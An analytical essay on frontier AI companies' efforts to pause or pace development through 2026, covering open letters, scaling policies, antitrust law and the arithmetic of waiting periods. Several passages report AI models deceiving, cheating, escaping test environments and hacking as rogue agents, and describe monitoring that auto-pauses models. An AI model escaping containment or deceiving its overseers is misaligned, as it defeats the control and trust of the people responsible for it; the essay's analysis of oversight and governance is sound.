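Governments have agreed on very little, but AI companies don't need a treaty to slow down. Only a few companies are at the frontier, their leaders know each other, and several of those leaders say AI is advancing too fast. If rivals can restrain themselves at all, these companies should find it easier than two hostile states would.

### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak,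 and Elon Musk.

No major AI company paused in response to the March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so for a while OpenAI did what the letter asked, although it had not agreed to. Elon Musk signed the letter and set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month.

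The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he now thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

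This is a good argument about laboratory research. But companies and governments could also have used a pause in 2023 to work out how to verify a later pause, work that did not require better models. Three years later, employees of the same companies were complaining that nobody had done it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. The company promised to pause if those safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals were doing. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI.

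Anthropic's promise to pause alone became weaker over time. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable safeguards, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

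A company that had made caution part of its identity promised to hold back even if others did not, but withdrew the promise within two and a half years because of its competitors, as the competition argument predicts.

The clause about adding little risk has the same flaw as the argument "if we stop, the others will carry on". Each company can be right that it adds little risk by itself, even as the companies together remove all the safeguards.

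The condition about leading the race makes more sense, because a company in third place does not delay the frontier by stopping. But even the leader can delay it only by the length of its lead. If the next company is two months behind and the leader stops for six months, the frontier stands still for two months and then the other company advances it.

### The July statement and the first pauses

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a report published on 4 June in which Anthropic warned that AI systems might be designing their own successors within two years. Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause together.

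In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier on purpose. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

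The signatories included Dario Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They help decide how fast their companies go, so they were describing pressure that they put on one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This is valuable in a trust dilemma because a public list of names lets each company see how many people at its rivals are worried.

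Two AI companies have paused some of their training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped from its test environment. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) puts OpenAI's pause at two weeks. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. OpenAI also installed monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

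A company can therefore stop training for a few weeks despite competition. But both companies stopped to repair a fault, not to slow the AI industry. The repairs also served their own interests, because a model that attacks other people's computers can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

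### Nine hours in September

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had started to speed up AI research, and the summer's incidents had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could do enormous damage. Amodei says that pacing does not mean an end to training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. He proposed three steps:

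1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally risky.
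3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step would make promises to slow down more believable, though it would not slow anyone down by itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, when risk is moderate, rivals can keep to a slower pace only if each finds out quickly when the other cheats. An evaluator working inside a company should find out sooner than a journalist.

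*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the responses to Dario Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and at 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who cofounded Google DeepMind, wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work. By then, the leaders of the four biggest AI companies had all publicly endorsed a slower pace.

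The companies had not agreed on how much to slow down. Altman went furthest, calling the idea of embedded evaluators great and saying OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk had previously endorsed a slowdown by signing the 2023 letter, but still started a new AI company.

Amodei also wrote that pacing within democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than that lead. This applies the rule about a leading company to a leading country. It treats the lead as a fixed amount of time, although a follower that depends on copying the leader would slow down too.

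*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that President Trump responded the next day by blaming "negative forces" for the warnings. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium the same day. He said he would like technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, although the companies had just said they could not do this properly without the government.

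David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had already objected on the Saturday night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that suit them. Whatever Sacks's motives were, the dare was a reasonable test. A company gives up nothing by endorsing a slowdown that requires a law, because nobody has to slow down until the law passes, but it puts itself at a disadvantage if it slows down alone.

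### Antitrust law

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. The four want to represent all paying subscribers in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the public endorsements of 12 September amounted to an agreement to improve products more slowly, and that customers would get less for their money. They also cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination had begun months earlier.

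American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Competitors may usually write safety standards together, but an agreement to release better models less often would look more like a limit on output, even if the companies made it for safety.

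The plaintiffs do not object if each company decides to slow down by itself. They object to a deal that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". (Their lead lawyer is worried about AI too. He said it could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.)

Antitrust law allows an AI company to slow down alone, which puts it at a competitive disadvantage, but may forbid companies from agreeing to slow down together, which would work. Companies that sell the same product face a prisoner's dilemma, since they would all earn more if they all kept prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the rest. Antitrust law deliberately stops them from escaping this dilemma by agreeing on prices, because customers benefit when they compete. When AI companies say that competition prevents them from slowing down, part of the obstacle is therefore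 a statute that Congress can change.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to coordinate on safety. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes their answers. Almost none of them wanted Congress to pass an exemption, and one warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. The most common view was that existing law is good enough but government guidance would help. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to sue.

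One expert doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case involving the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. An agreement to slow AI down because competition makes it dangerous would face the same objection.

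A business review letter would reassure the companies less than the experts suggest. In it, the Justice Department would state only what it plans to do, and customers could still sue, as they did in September. Huamani notes that Amodei's essay had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. However, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's wish for an exemption a ruse.

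Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle to a rule that Congress imposes than to an agreement among companies. If a statute required every company to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research, the companies could comply without agreeing on anything. Antitrust law also does not prevent a company from waiting on its own, and Altman said that OpenAI did not need a new law or an exemption before it worked on safety.

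### What the companies did next

OpenAI paused training for a second time on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security improvements the company made after the first pause had proved insufficient. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 gives the fullest account of the announcement in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again"). In a document called "Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities", OpenAI said that it had stopped training and evaluating its newest models and running them with access to tools. It would abandon the affected training run and start a new one, and it expected it might have to pause again. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as usual.

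Four days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally enforceable. Basu's summary mentions no limit on the speed of AI development. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

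On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two voluntary steps by Anthropic. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend).

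Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it differs from the pauses of August and September because Anthropic slowed down before anything had gone wrong. The delay is also the clearest response so far to Sacks's dare.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish how it used its chips in December.

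The companies kept competing throughout. Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, a few days before it called for a slowdown in June. The Decoder reports that it released Claude Fable 5 the same month. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a personal assistant and several other products. It was also reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion. In a draft prospectus that leaked that week, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By mid-November, outside testers were comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both newer than anything available in the summer. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay.

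Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The company could still raise money privately, so this was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds.

Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay announced in November either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent that morning, to $98.85, compared with $83 at the listing. One morning's trading proves little, and investors might react differently to a delay of a year.

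### How much time the waits buy

Amodei wants a law with a much longer wait than Anthropic's. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. To see what such a wait does, suppose that a new model makes AI research *r* times as fast as the old one did. During a wait of *W* days, researchers keep working with the old model, so they lose only the extra speed. The delay for each generation of models is

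*W* × (1 − 1/*r*).

If the new model would have made research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait costs less than five days. Over six generations, the delays add up as follows, provided that the generations are further apart than the wait:

| Gain in research speed from each new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 17 days | 72 days | 108 days |
| 1.5× | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |
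| 2× | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a far more detailed model and got figures close to the middle row. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by three and a half to five months. The same waits would delay the point at which AI could fully take over AI research by less, about two weeks and two months respectively. All these numbers are very uncertain, and they assume that the developer applies the wait to every new model from now on, including small improvements.

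The mathematician Olle Häggström was much angrier, though he reached a larger figure of 84 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six generations, assuming no progress at all during each wait, which he offers as the most generous case. In an earlier post, he had compared Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

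The six-week delay in pretraining is longer than the 14-day wait but probably matters less. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and can use what they learn once training starts. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, since six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its rivals but barely delays AI in general if those rivals don't wait too.

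The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic would adopt the short wait on its own but not the long one. At a 1.5-fold gain, the short wait adds about five days to each generation, which Anthropic can easily tolerate. A 90-day wait adds 30 days to each generation. After three generations, Anthropic would be three months behind where it would have been without the wait, and a competitor that hadn't waited would probably have overtaken it. A law would delay every company by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

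Under Amodei's rule, American companies could accept such a law even if China ignored it. The longest wait he proposes would delay the automation of office work by about five months, and Epoch AI estimated the average American lead over China at seven months. That leaves only about two months, which a second such law would use up.

### Whether one company should stop alone

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop without waiting for a law. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He belongs to a camp that calls its position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander wrote an essay against it in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin defended it in response.

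A commenter responding to StanislavKrym uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate the case against stopping. Suppose superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic stops and nobody follows, superintelligence still gets built, but its chance of going well is 20 percentage points lower.

But if Anthropic stopped, the others might follow. Suppose that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent. Stopping would then be the better choice if the others were more than 57 per cent likely to follow. That figure assumes that Anthropic would certainly win the race if it carried on. If it had only an even chance of winning, carrying on would give a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome instead of 80, and stopping would be better if the others were more than 29 per cent likely to follow.

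These figures are guesses, but they show where the two sides disagree. People who want Anthropic to stop think that such a dramatic gesture would sway governments and rivals, or that Anthropic's models are hardly safer than anyone else's. Amodei rejects both views, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

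He also thinks a leading company has influence that it would lose by quitting, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but points out that Anthropic makes everyone else race harder by racing to superintelligence in order to set an example. Anthropic is then partly responsible for the other companies' 60 per cent chance in the calculation above.

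Lifland's proposal falls between these positions. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it was serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, and go as slowly as they could without losing. Unlike with an unconditional stop, if the United States was wrong about China, it would lose only the time it had spent paused.

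### Three predictions

People who see these events as the first steps towards coordination can cite the spread of embedded evaluators, which fits the "Race to the Top" prediction. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, Altman promised within days to do the same, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord that called for outside evaluators. But evaluators hardly slow a company down. If companies are starting to coordinate, practices that do slow them down should spread too. OpenAI or Google would adopt a waiting period in the first months of 2027, Anthropic would lengthen its own, and pretraining would start later than January if the security work wasn't finished.

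Häggström and the AI Futures Project think the steps are real but far too small. They would expect the next training run to begin roughly on schedule and the voluntary wait to stay at about two weeks. The wait might disappear if a rival took the lead. Measures of AI capability would show no slowdown, because a delay of a few days per generation would be too small to detect.

Sacks suspects that the companies mainly want to shape regulation. If so, we would expect them to push hardest for rules that burden newcomers more than themselves, and to lose interest in restraint once they have those rules or the pressure from Congress fades. Some of the evidence is against him. The second essay opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and argues that Congress should leave companies fully liable for the harm they cause. A company that wanted protection would usually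 ask for the opposite. But a trillion-dollar firm can pay for a team of resident evaluators much more easily than a start-up can.

The new Congress meets in January, when Anthropic plans to start pretraining. If Congress passes no law, the companies will have to decide whether to keep waiting without one, and their rivals will be able to see what they do.
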